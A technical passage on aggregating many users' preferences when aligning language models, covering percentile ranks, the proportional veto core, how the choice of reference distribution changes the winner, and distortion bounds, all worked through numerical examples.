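The veto core thus avoids the sudden switch at 50 percent that Kim and colleagues criticize in the Borda count, but it gives the lone user in the first row a policy rank of only 0.01. Guaranteeing that user a rank of 1/e would require p to be at most 0.63, and the other 99 users would block such a policy. A developer cannot always satisfy both conditions, so they must decide whether a user's claim to a decent result should depend on how many others share it.

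With 1,000 candidate answers, a veto over policies protects users very little, because random mixtures of the answers all have nearly the same expected reward. If 90 percent of users have identical, normally distributed rewards, the core guarantees them an expected reward only about 0.04 standard deviations above that of a random answer. The same veto over single outputs guarantees them the 90th percentile, about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Vetoes over single outputs are therefore more useful for language models, and they work without randomizing.

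### Finding a core output by sampling

A developer may not be able to consult every user. Chooi and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only samples of outputs and users:

1. Draw τ outputs from the reference distribution.
2. Pick a user at random and strike the output that this user likes least among those left.
3. Repeat the second step until one output remains.

The winner belongs to the core for the given ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

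τ = (8/ε²) · ln[(32/(ε²δ)) · ln(32/(ε²δ))]

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 32/(ε²δ) is 64,000 and its logarithm is 11.07. Their product is about 708,000, which has a logarithm of 13.47. Multiplying 13.47 by 800 gives about 10,800 outputs, and the algorithm needs one fewer strike than the number of outputs.

The number of users does not appear in the formula because the sample has to represent only one group and one set for each of the τ outputs, rather than every subset of the users. Suppose the developer has drawn an output y that lies outside the core. Some group T and some set S then have shares that add up to more than 1 + ε. The probability that T's share in the sample falls more than ε/4 short of its true value is at most exp(−τε²/8), and the same bound holds for S. If neither share falls that far short, the two sampled shares still add up to more than 1. The sampled members of T can then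 block y within the sample, so y cannot be the last output left.

Drawing a core output is much easier than recognizing one. The core has a mass of at least ε, so ln(1/δ)/ε draws contain one of its members with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the two requirements compare as follows:

| ε | Draws that contain a core output | Draws the algorithm uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10,800 |
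| 0.05 | 60 | 47,900 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1,474,000 |

Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the growth with 1/ε² in the worst case. Suppose there are only two outputs, half the users prefer each, and the reference gives one output slightly more than 0.5 + ε of the mass. The users who prefer the more common output block the other, so the winner depends on which output is more common. Finding out which one it is is like telling which way a slightly biased coin leans, and the number of tosses required grows with 1/ε². The same problem arises with users if the two outputs are equally likely and slightly more than 0.5 + ε of the users prefer one of them.

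Protecting small minorities requires a large sample. A group whose share of the users is at most ε cannot block any result, and the minimum of 1/n − ε for a single user is positive only if ε is below 1/n. At ε = 0.1, a result can be in the core even if 9 percent of the users all hate it. Protecting a group of 2 percent requires an ε below 0.02, which raises the required sample size to the hundreds of thousands.

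The formula gives a larger sample than necessary, though. Allowing each share to fall almost ε/2 short instead of ε/4 reduces the sample for ε = 0.1 to about 2,400. A developer who has a reward model for every user doesn't need to sample users. If all users strike an equal share of the sampled outputs, the same argument gives about 500 outputs for ε = 0.1 and 72,000 for ε = 0.01.

The algorithm would be impractical without reward models. A person can find the worst of many outputs by comparing two, then comparing the worse one with the next, and so on. Running the algorithm this way with 10,800 outputs takes about 58 million comparisons. Chooi and colleagues prove that finding a core member for n users and m outputs can require about nm/2 comparisons, which is as many as this procedure uses. With reward models, each comparison only requires two scores, which the developer can reuse.

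### Measuring how far an output is from the core

A developer may also want to judge an output that came from somewhere else, such as another voting rule or a human editor. Chooi and colleagues define its critical ε as the smallest ε at which it belongs to the core. For a finite reference, this is

critical ε = max over groups T of [ |T|/n + μ(S_T) ] − 1

where S_T is the set of outputs that every member of T prefers to y. In the example with four of ten users and seven of ten outputs, it is 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1. An output with a critical ε of 0 is in the core. One with a critical ε of 0.1 would be in the core if every group gave up votes worth 10 percent of all users.

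With 100 users there are about 10^30 groups, too many to check one by one. Chooi and colleagues, generalizing a method by Ianovski and Kondratev, turn the search into a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly. Picture a network of pipes that carries water from a source through the users and the outputs to a drain. For a reference of m equally likely outputs that includes y, the pipes are:

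- from the source to each user, with capacity m
- from each output other than y to the drain, with capacity n
- from a user to an output, with unlimited capacity, if the user prefers y to that output

The task is to stop the flow by cutting pipes with the smallest possible total capacity K. The users whose pipes stay open form the group T. Water can then reach every output that some member of T likes less than y, so the pipes from those outputs to the drain must be cut. The remaining outputs are the ones that all members prefer to y. A cheap cut therefore corresponds to a large group with a large common set, and

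critical ε = (2nm − n − K)/(nm) − 1

In the example, suppose the other six users like y best. The smallest cut closes the pipes to those six users, which have a total capacity of 60, and the pipes from the two outputs that the four objectors like less than y, which have a total capacity of 20. So K = 80, and the formula gives (200 − 10 − 80)/100 − 1 = 0.1, as before.

We can also prove that an output y is in the core at ε = 0 without searching through groups. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes how to do this when users and outputs can have any weights. Each user distributes their veto weight, 1/n if all users count equally, over outputs that they like no better than y. The output y is in the core exactly when the users can do this so that every output receives its own reference weight. Such a distribution is a proof that anyone can check line by line.

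Rossi's work also exposes a weakness of references built from samples. Suppose a developer writes a new output z that every user prefers to y, but z is not in the reference and so has no weight. The users can't use z to block y, and y may have a critical ε of 0. Rossi proves that giving every candidate at least a small positive weight removes such outputs from the core when ε = 0. With a positive ε, z would need a weight above ε, so an arbitrarily small weight is no longer enough. In that case, it helps to include z among the candidates and choose the core output with the highest average percentile. Anything that blocks z also blocks y, so z is in the core whenever y is, and its average percentile is at least as high.

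### Majority rule and near-duplicates

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, helps groups find a statement that their members can agree on. It already uses a model of each member's preferences. A language model writes 16 statements, the preference models predict how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks one. The system does this four times. Then the members rank the four winners, and the same rule picks the final statement.

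That rule is Schulze's method, which compares statements in pairs by majority vote and picks the one that beats all others, if there is one. Chooi and colleagues object that such a rule can override a large minority to please a slight majority. In the five-user example that introduced the Borda count, Schulze's method picks A, the majority's favorite. The two users who rank A last can block it, since they make up 0.4 of the users and prefer 0.67 of the reference to it. Only B is in the core. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but this doesn't protect any particular group. In the simulations by Chooi and colleagues, winners under Schulze's method also had a larger critical ε on average than winners under the Borda count.

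Protecting minorities can leave voters worse off overall. Kizilkaya and Kempe measure this effect in a model where voters and options are points in space, and voters are worse off the farther they are from the winner. The best deterministic rules that use only rankings always choose a winner whose total distance from voters is at most 3 times the lowest possible. With m options, the total distance for a member of the proportional veto core can reach 2m − 1 times the lowest possible, or 19 times with ten options. These are worst cases, and the core may also contain much better options.

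Kizilkaya and Kempe analyze a family of rules between these extremes. Each voter approves their k favorite options and then casts k vetoes, starting with the options they like least. Each veto cancels one approval. With ten options and k = 3, any group of more than a third of the voters can always exclude an option that they all rank last, and the cost factor is at most 7. With k = 10, any group of more than a tenth can do so, but the bound on the cost factor rises to 19.

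Tessler and colleagues chose Schulze's method because it is clone-proof, meaning adding copies of a statement doesn't change which position wins. This is an advantage when a language model writes the options, since it may express one idea in dozens of ways and another only once. Copies do affect the veto core, because they add to the mass of the sets that groups use for blocking.

Chooi and colleagues argue that the number of copies of a statement can be informative. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 as a single option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, any group with more than 1 percent of the users can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral statements. Chooi and colleagues add that clone-proofness only covers statements that every user treats as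 interchangeable, and that near-copies can still change the winner under Schulze's method.

If the rare statement in their example is instead a good compromise that 98 percent of the users prefer, the other 2 percent can still block it, only because the model seldom generates it. The veto core is therefore hard to defend when the frequencies are an accident of how the model generates text, or when participants can raise the frequencies by submitting the same idea many times. Chooi and colleagues accept that the reference distribution must be one that users broadly agree to.

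## Choosing the reference distribution, and how the choice changes the winner

Changing the reference distribution can change the winner even if every user's preferences stay the same. Suppose an assistant can give four answers to a question. A is brief, B is thorough, C is brief but contains a mistake, and D is thorough but contains a mistake. User 1 cares most about brevity and ranks them A, C, B, D. User 2 cares most about thoroughness and ranks them B, D, A, C. The table shows the users' mid-ranks under one reference distribution and under another that swaps the shares of C and D.

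| Answer | Share | Users 1 and 2 | Sum | Share after swap | Users 1 and 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.95, 0.65 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 0.95, 0.25 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.25, 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 0.65, 0.95 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.90 |

A wins under the first reference and B under the second. The gap between a user's ranks for A and B is the share of the reference that the user places between them, plus half the combined share of A and B. Under the first reference, user 1 places only C between them, so A leads by 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. User 2 places only D between them, so B leads by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore wins whenever the reference model makes more mistakes in brief answers than in thorough ones.

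The winner also changes under the other rules. Under the first reference, A has the highest minimum percentile and is the only answer in the veto core at ε = 0. After the swap, both are true of B instead.

This dependence conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's choice between A and B to depend only on how its members compare A with B. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that when there are at least three options, any rule that builds a group ranking from individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies this independence condition must copy one person's ranking. To avoid that, a method that uses only rankings has to give up one of these two conditions, and percentile methods give up independence.

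### How someone could exploit the choice

With many users, the choice of reference can override a large majority. Under the first reference, A has the highest average percentile if more than 30 percent of users share user 1's ranking. Under the second, B does if more than 30 percent share user 2's. The choice of reference therefore decides the winner whenever the split between the two rankings is between 30:70 and 70:30.

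Whoever writes the reference model's prompt can exploit this. Telling the model to keep answers short would produce more brief answers, including flawed ones, and so help A. This works without altering any reward model or improving A. Inferior copies of A are enough, because user 1 ranks them between A and B while user 2 ranks them below both. Filtering out long outputs during sampling has the same effect, and either change could look like routine engineering.

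The choice of reference cannot reverse a unanimous preference, because any user who prefers y to y′ gives y a percentile rank at least as high as that of y′ under any reference.

### Vetoes can switch with only two outputs

With two outputs, the choice of reference doesn't change which one has the higher average percentile. Each user's mid-rank is exactly 0.5 higher for the output they prefer, so the majority's choice always wins. The veto core does depend on the reference.

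Suppose half the users prefer A, half prefer B, and ε = 0.05. A group of half the users can block an output if they prefer more than 1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the reference distribution to it. If the reference produces A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, the users who prefer A can block B, but the others can't block A, so only A is in the core. Reversing these percentages leaves only B in the core. If the reference produces each output between 45 and 55 percent of the time, neither group can block the other's preferred output, so both are in the core.

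Chooi and colleagues use a pair of references like this to prove that finding a core output can require a large sample. They set the shares to exactly 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, but their definition requires more than 0.5 + ε for blocking, so both outputs would be in the core. Slightly more unequal shares would fix the proof. The example would also work unchanged under the definition Alamdari and colleagues use for policies, in which reaching the threshold is enough.

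When there are only two outputs, A and B, the users who prefer A can block B if their share of all users plus A's share of the reference exceeds 1 + ε. The two shares count equally, so a ten-percentage-point drop in A's share of the reference offsets a ten-point gain in its support. Even if 90 percent of users prefer A, the other 10 percent can block it at ε = 0.05 when the reference produces A only 4 percent of the time and B the other 96 percent.

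The same trade-off applies in the example by Chooi and colleagues, where a minority of more than 1 percent can block a rare insult. If someone changed the prompt so that 30 percent of the statements were insults, the minority would have to exceed 30 percent to block one.

As a simple example of the effect, suppose 60 percent of users always prefer a longer answer, the other 40 percent always prefer a shorter one, and answers can have up to 500 words. In a terse reference distribution, half of the answers have fewer than 150 words and 60 percent have fewer than 180. In a wordy one, half have fewer than 300 words and 60 percent have fewer than 350.

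| Rule | Winner with terse reference | Winner with wordy reference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average percentile | 500 words | 500 words |
| Highest minimum percentile | 150 words | 300 words |
| Veto core at ε = 0 | 180 words | 350 words |

Maximizing the minimum percentile always picks an answer of the reference's median length, and the veto core picks one longer than 60 percent of the reference outputs. Both rules pick a compromise, but its length depends on what the reference model usually writes. Maximizing the average percentile picks the longest answer under both references because that answer is the majority's first choice.

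### A uniform reference over policies

Alamdari and colleagues rank each policy against a uniform distribution over the occupancy polytope. One advantage is that nobody has to choose a model or a prompt. The uniform reference also fits voting theory, where most rules are neutral, meaning that swapping the names of two options swaps their results. Chooi and colleagues observe that such rules implicitly give all options equal weight.

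But the result still depends on what counts as a separate option. Suppose one user wants answer A and another wants B. The policy with the highest minimum percentile gives each answer half the time. If the developer lists A twice with slightly different wording, the possible policies form a triangle, and a share p² of them give some version of A with probability p or less. The first user's percentile is then p² and the second's is 1 − p². These are equal when p is about 0.71, so the policy meant to treat both users fairly now gives A 71 percent of the time.

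With infinitely many options, a uniform reference can also give zero probability to the only ones users like. Chooi and colleagues describe 100 users choosing a number between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine like only 0, and one likes only 1. Both numbers have zero probability under the uniform distribution. If the percentile rank counts ties in full, every number has a rank of 1 for every user, so 0 and 0.37 have the same average percentile. Mid-ranks separate them, giving 0 an average of 0.995 and 0.37 an average of 0.5.

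They don't help the veto core, which ignores ranks. The 99 users can't block 0.37 because the only number they prefer to it has no mass. The outcome is even stranger if the users must break their ties. For example, if the lone user puts 0 last, that user can block it, because all other numbers together have a mass of 1.

For language models, an even bigger problem is the narrow spread of returns among random policies. It follows from how these policies distribute their probability. Suppose there are ℓ possible outputs, and a user's rewards for them have a standard deviation of σ. A random policy gives output j a probability w_j, which is 1/ℓ on average. For a uniform distribution over policies, a standard calculation gives

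Var(w_j) = (ℓ − 1) / (ℓ²(ℓ + 1)) and Cov(w_j, w_k) = −1 / (ℓ²(ℓ + 1))

The policy's expected reward is the sum of w_j · r_j over all outputs. Adding up the variances and covariances shows that its standard deviation across policies is

σ / √(ℓ + 1)

This standard deviation is 0.30σ with ten outputs and 0.01σ with 10,000. In the second case, a gain of 0.03σ over the average reward is three standard deviations, which puts a policy near the 99.9th percentile. The user would barely notice the improvement. If the rewards are normally distributed and the policy raises all of them by 0.03σ, its outputs beat random ones only 50.8 percent of the time.

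Real language models also differ greatly from the policies in this reference. A random policy over 10,000 outputs gives its most likely output a probability of about 0.1 percent on average, while a trained model often puts most of its probability on a few outputs.

A uniform distribution over every possible text would be useless as well, since most texts are gibberish and any sensible answer would have a rank near 1. The developer therefore needs a list of candidates. A language model usually has to write it, so the developer still has to choose a model and a prompt, which the uniform reference was supposed to avoid.

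### Using a language model as the reference

One option is a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Chooi and colleagues suggest that it might be neutral enough for many purposes. They cite a 2024 study by Rozado as evidence that base models seem more politically moderate than models with further training. But a base model reflects what people have written, and some groups write far more than others. It also continues whatever text it gets, so its outputs depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and many don't answer the question.

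The effect of useless outputs in the reference depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose a share w of the reference is nonsense that every user ranks below all the proper answers. A proper answer with percentile F among the proper answers then has percentile w + (1 − w)F in the full reference. This doesn't change the order of the proper answers by average or minimum percentile across users.

But any guaranteed percentile becomes a weaker guarantee. With 30 percent nonsense, an answer at a user's 37th percentile is only at the 10th percentile of the proper answers. The nonsense also weakens vetoes. To block an answer, a group with 40 percent of the users normally has to prefer 60 percent of the reference to it. With 30 percent nonsense, the group has to prefer 86 percent of the proper answers. A group with 30 percent of the users or less can't block any proper answer, even if it prefers all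 the other proper answers, because those make up at most 70 percent of the reference.

A model that has already been trained as an assistant produces much less nonsense. If people already use that model, the average percentile can also easily be read as a win rate against it. However, the developer's earlier choices become part of the standard. If training has made the model cautious, cautious answers are common and count for more when users compare bolder ones.

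An assistant may also repeat nearly the same answer, which makes that answer harder to veto. An output's own probability under the reference distribution doesn't count toward the set of outputs that a group prefers to it, so a group can block the output only if the group's share of the users is larger than the output's share of the reference plus ε. If the model gives one answer 70 percent of the time, only a group with more than 70 percent of the users can block it, so the 30 percent who hate it cannot, even if they all agree on a better one.

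Chooi and colleagues also mention fine-tuning a model specifically to supply the reference outputs. This could reduce nonsense and repetition, but someone would have to decide what the model should learn.

### Building the reference from the users

The developer could instead weight every user equally in the reference distribution. In their experiments, Chooi and colleagues pick a user at random, describe that user to a language model and ask it to write a statement from that user's point of view. If a group makes up 20 percent of users, about 20 percent of the statements are then written from its members' points of view, even if the model would rarely express the group's views without those descriptions.

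This method favors larger groups in two ways, because they have more votes and supply more of the reference statements. Suppose 60 percent of users belong to one camp and 40 percent to another, and each camp prefers all of its own statements to the other's. The majority then prefers 60 percent of the reference to any minority statement. It can block a statement if it prefers more than 40 percent of the reference to it, so it can block all of the minority's statements, but the minority can't do the same to the majority.

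The minority still influences which of the majority's statements wins. Its members prefer their own 40 percent of the reference to all of those statements, so they can block one if they also agree that more than another 20 percent of the reference is better than it. They can therefore block all but the mildest third of the majority's statements, which they couldn't do if the winner were chosen by average percentile.

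Research on voting gives some support to this kind of reference. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) allows arbitrary weights for the options and interprets them as public support. If each user likes their own statement best, the weights equal the options' shares of first choices. When users and options are modeled as points in space, the weights determine how far a core option can fall short of the best option. The figures below give the worst-case ratio of a core option's total distance to users to the lowest possible total, with ten options.

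| Weight of an option in the reference | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 3 |
| 1 point per first choice, ½ per second choice | 4 |
| Share of top-three choices | 7 |
| Borda points | 11 |
| Equal weights | 19 |

Kizilkaya and Kempe proved the figures for top-three choices and equal weights. The figures for half points and Borda points follow from bounds by Rossi. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, the factor is 1 plus twice the sum of the points for all positions.

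Achieving a low factor leaves small groups with less power to exclude an option. With first-choice weights, users who all rank an option last may need to be a majority to exclude it, while with equal weights they need only be more than a tenth of all users.

Rossi points out that first-choice weights also give no weight to a compromise option that everybody ranks second, so users can't use it to block anything worse. Adding a small weight to every option helps here too, at least when all users agree that one option is better than another. To keep the factor at 3 with 100 users and ten options, the added weight must be less than 1/890.

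The method also assumes that a language model can write what a user would have written. If the statements it writes for one group are caricatures, even that group's members will dislike their share of the reference outputs.

### Weighting outputs by users' utilities

Chooi and colleagues propose another reference that gives outputs more weight if users value them more. Each user i has a nonnegative utility u_i(y) for every output, scaled so that the user's utilities add up to 1. The reference is the average over users:

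μ(y) = [u_1(y) + … + u_n(y)] / n

An output's share of the reference is then its share of the total utility. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, this gives 0 a share of 0.99 and 1 a share of 0.01. The 99 users who like 0 can now block every other number, so the core contains only 0.

Their Theorem 6.1 describes when a popular set of outputs must contain the whole core. Suppose at least a share x + ε of the users prefer every output in a set S to every output outside it, and S has more than a share 1 − x of the total utility. These users all prefer S to any given output outside it, and

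μ(S) > 1 − x ≥ 1 − |T|/n + ε

where T is the group of users. They can therefore block everything outside S. The proof doesn't use any special property of utilities and works for any reference that gives S enough mass. The utility weights only give that mass a meaning.

With x = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem implies that an output is the only one in the core if 51 percent of users rank it first and it has more than half the total utility. Chooi and colleagues state a corollary for single outputs that requires an output to have only more than a share x of the total utility, instead of more than 1 − x. The corollary holds when x is at least ½ but can fail when x is smaller. Suppose 40 percent of users value only A and 60 percent value only B. With x = 0.35 and ε = 0.01, both outputs meet the corollary's conditions, but they can't both be the only output in the core, and B's supporters in fact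 block A.

More seriously, this reference requires utilities that are comparable between users, which percentile ranks were meant to avoid. In the example from the beginning, user 1's rewards for A and B are 4 and 1, and user 2's are 1 and 3. Dividing each user's rewards by their total and averaging across users gives A a mass of 0.525, so only A is in the core at ε = 0. Adding 10 to both of user 1's rewards changes none of that user's choices, but it lowers A's mass to 0.405, so B wins.

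Taking the exponential of the rewards before dividing would remove the effect of the constant, but the scale would matter again. Doubling user 2's rewards would lower A's mass from 0.536 to 0.485 and change the winner from A to B. Users could also gain by exaggerating how much they care about their favorite.

### What remains of the 1/e guarantee

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every user a rank of at least 1/e. Their proof covers only a uniform reference, but the guarantee extends to any log-concave reference, meaning one whose density has a concave logarithm. Examples include uniform distributions over convex sets, normal distributions, and references in which the logarithm of a policy's weight falls with the square of its distance from the current model.

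A short argument shows why. Let X be a user's expected return from a random reference policy, and let G(v) be the probability that X is at most v. If the reference is log-concave, so are the density of X and the function G, by standard results in probability. G(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the mean of ln G(X) is −1. Because ln G is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

ln G(E[X]) ≥ E[ln G(X)] = −1

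Expected return is linear, so E[X] is the user's return from the average policy in the reference distribution. Every user therefore gives that policy a rank of at least 1/e.

For an arbitrary reference over a d-dimensional space of policies, the guarantee falls to 1/(d + 1), by the centerpoint theorem. A policy gives every user a rank of at least 1/(d + 1) if no user prefers more than d/(d + 1) of the reference to it. Suppose a flat cut through the space leaves more than d/(d + 1) of the reference on one side. That side excludes less than 1/(d + 1) of the reference, so any d + 1 such sides together exclude less than the whole and must share a policy. By Helly's theorem, all such sides then share a policy, however many users there are.

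With ℓ outputs to one prompt, d is ℓ − 1, so the guarantee is only 1/ℓ. The reference that always reaches this limit contains ℓ equally likely policies, each of which always gives a different output. If each user dislikes a different output, any policy may give an output that some user dislikes, and only one of the ℓ reference policies is no better for that user. With 10,000 outputs and 100 users, the counting argument for n users gives a better guarantee of about 1/100, which is still low.

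A language model developer could avoid nearly identical returns by using a reference whose policies put most of their probability on a few outputs. The Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over mixtures, has a parameter c that controls how evenly the policies spread their probability. The standard deviation of a user's returns is σ/√(c + 1), and the uniform reference corresponds to c = ℓ. Setting c to 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.71σ for any number of outputs. But the distribution is not log-concave when c is below ℓ, so the developer loses the general guarantee of 1/e.

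The veto core doesn't have this problem, because it guarantees each user a percentile of at least 1/n − ε under every reference. Whether a given percentile is worth having still depends on what the reference contains.

### Checking the winner under several references

Because no reference is clearly right, the developer should recompute the winner under several references. Suppose 45 percent of users rank the four answers from the first example as user 1 does, and 55 percent rank them as user 2 does. A and B each keep a 0.1 share of the reference distribution, while the shares of the flawed answers C and D vary. The shares in this table are invented.

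| Reference | Share of C | Share of D | Lead in average percentile | Veto core at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.40 | 0.40 | B by 0.05 | B |
| Model told to be brief | 0.60 | 0.20 | A by 0.15 | A |
| Model told to be thorough | 0.20 | 0.60 | B by 0.25 | B |
| Answers written for random users | 0.36 | 0.44 | B by 0.09 | B |

B wins under three of the four references, but the result isn't robust because an instruction to be brief reverses it.

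Replacing a share η of the reference outputs changes the gap between a user's ranks for two answers by at most η, so it also changes the lead in average percentile by at most η. To erase a lead, someone would therefore have to replace at least that share of the reference. B's lead of 0.05 can disappear if someone replaces 5 percent of the reference, for example by turning flawed thorough answers into flawed brief ones. Its lead of 0.25 would remain after any change to less than a quarter of the reference. With 1,000 reference outputs, sampling error gives the lead a standard error of up to 0.016, so a lead of 0.02 may be due to chance.

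The developer doesn't need to test every mixture of the chosen references. A percentile rank under a mixture is the weighted average of the ranks under its parts, so an output with the highest average percentile under every reference also wins under all their mixtures. If an output gives every user at least a certain percentile under each reference, it also does so under every mixture. An output that is in the veto core under each reference at a given ε is also in it under every mixture, because the output's critical ε under a mixture can't exceed the weighted average of its critical ε under each reference.

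Most of the additional cost comes from generating and scoring outputs, which takes four times as much work with four references as with one.

If the references disagree, the developer can choose the output whose worst result is least bad. In the table, A's highest critical ε is 0.25, with the model told to be thorough, and B's is 0.15, with the model told to be brief, so B is the safer choice. Someone could still manipulate this method by adding a reference that favors brief answers strongly enough to make A the safer choice. The developer should therefore fix the list of references before seeing which output wins. The list should also include models from different developers, because models with similar training may share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

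## What percentile ranks discard, and when that gives a bad result

Percentile ranks don't record how much a user cares about the difference between two outputs. Even a well-chosen reference distribution doesn't restore this information, and sometimes the winning output depends on it.

### Mild preferences can outvote a serious harm

Suppose an assistant picks one lunch recipe for three people. Recipe A contains peanuts and recipe B doesn't. Users 1 and 2 mildly prefer A, but user 3 is allergic to peanuts. Four percent of the reference recipes contain peanuts, and user 3 puts them all last, which gives A a mid-rank of 0.02.

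| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Recipe B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

A wins. User 3's ranks for the two recipes differ by 0.40, and the gap would be the same if user 3 merely found peanuts dull.

To find such cases, a developer can choose the winner again using z-scores. If the differences user 3 sees among peanut-free recipes are small compared with the harm of an allergic reaction, A and B are about 5 of that user's standard deviations apart. Users 1 and 2 each prefer A by only about 0.67 standard deviations if their rewards are normally distributed, so B wins easily. When the two methods disagree, the result depends on the sizes of the gaps, and someone should look at the outputs. The test can miss a harm if the reward model has learned that user 3 always rejects peanuts but not how bad they are for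 that user.

One defense of percentiles is that comparison data don't show whether one of user 3's standard deviations matters as much as one of user 1's. But the developer knows that allergic reactions are harmful, and doesn't need a common scale to remove recipes with allergens before ranking the rest.

The other aggregation rules partly protect user 3. Maximizing the minimum percentile picks B, and this rule protects a lone user in a population of any size. But it doesn't distinguish a harm from a trivial complaint. If a fourth user puts B at 0.01 because of the garnish, the rule picks A again. Under the veto core at ε = 0, one user in three can block any output if they prefer more than two thirds of the reference to it, so user 3 can block A. To block A in a population of 100, a lone user would have to prefer more than 99 percent of the reference to it, and user 3 prefers only 96 percent.

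Mild preferences can also settle a conflict between strong ones. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average percentile | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

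Without type C, all three lengths would have an average percentile of 0.5, so type C users, who care least, decide the outcome. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But the medium summary also spares types A and B their worst outcome, so it isn't obviously the wrong choice.

They also analyzed a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Treating the four answers as options and the respondents' political leanings as user types, they found that the Borda count put the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. However, they estimated the rewards by assuming a particular link between rewards and the answers people choose, so the strengths of preference partly depend on that assumption.

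### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. They measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy that the method chooses. In their model, every user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each output and chooses between two outputs according to Bradley–Terry, with a reward gap of β · (u(y) − u(y′)), where β is the same for all users.

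If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many outputs, even with unlimited users. If people choose their worst possible output over their best 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. The chosen policy may then provide less than half of the achievable average utility.

Win rates can hide differences in average utility because choice probabilities level off as utility gaps grow. Suppose 18.7 percent of users have a utility of 1 for output A and 0 for everything else, while the others have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. With β = 4.6, the minority chooses A over any alternative 99 percent of the time, and the majority chooses the alternative 61 percent of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other output, even though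 A's average utility is 0.187 and the others' is 0.081.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count of such noisy comparisons has a distortion above D and at most D², which is about 5.5 here. A voting rule called maximal lotteries has a distortion of exactly D. It picks a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

These bounds for the Borda count don't cover percentile ranks from separate reward models, which can do much worse. Suppose 51 percent of users prefer B to A by 0.001 and 49 percent prefer A to B by 1, with each user's less preferred output worth 0. B has the higher average percentile, but A's average utility is about 960 times as high. In pooled comparisons, the majority would choose almost at random, and A would win 74 percent of the time. Ranking each user's outputs separately removes that randomness, so the nearly indifferent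 users count as much as everyone else. As the majority's preference shrinks toward zero, the ratio of A's average utility to B's grows without limit. Gölz and colleagues note that the Borda count has infinite distortion when the data contain only the order of preferences.

The lower bound D doesn't apply to a developer who has a reward model for each user, because its proof assumes anonymous users with one comparison each. Gölz and colleagues point out that many comparisons from one user would reveal that user's utilities up to an added constant. A developer could then sum the fitted rewards without loss. Percentile ranks discard this information by design.

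Using percentile ranks is a mistake if β, which measures how consistently a user chooses, is the same for everyone and utilities between 0 and 1 mean the same for everyone. If β differs between users, summing their rewards can favor some users just because they choose more consistently. A developer who accepts a common β therefore has little reason to use ranks.

Keeping a language model close to its starting model can increase the distortion from a pooled reward model. The distortion can grow exponentially with β if the compared outputs come from a very different distribution than the starting model's. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how large it is when the two distributions match, as they often would in training on percentiles.

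The loss is much smaller when users nearly agree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves this for a method that can give different groups different mixtures of outputs. Suppose the best single mixture for a group gives its members an average of 0.05 less utility than their individual favorites would. At β = 4.6, the group then loses at most 0.067 compared with that mixture, apart from estimation error. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mixture. A system that can answer users differently therefore leaves fewer conflicts to resolve through an aggregation rule.

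### Nearly indifferent users get a full vote

Ranks also enlarge tiny differences in reward when a user's rewards for the reference outputs are close together. Suppose user 1 ranks A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. User 2's rewards for the reference outputs are spread evenly between 2.000 and 2.010, with A at 2.003 and B at 2.007. Under Bradley–Terry, user 2 would choose B over A only 50.1 percent of the time. But user 2's ranks are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so B wins with a total of 1.3 to A's 1.1. User 2's reward gap of 0.004 decides the result, though it is far smaller than the error of any realistic reward model.

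Alamdari and colleagues exclude users who are exactly indifferent between all policies and rescale everyone else's returns to run from 0 to 1. A user whose returns differ by only a millionth across policies therefore gets full weight. Learned reward models almost never produce exact indifference, so in practice nearly everyone does.

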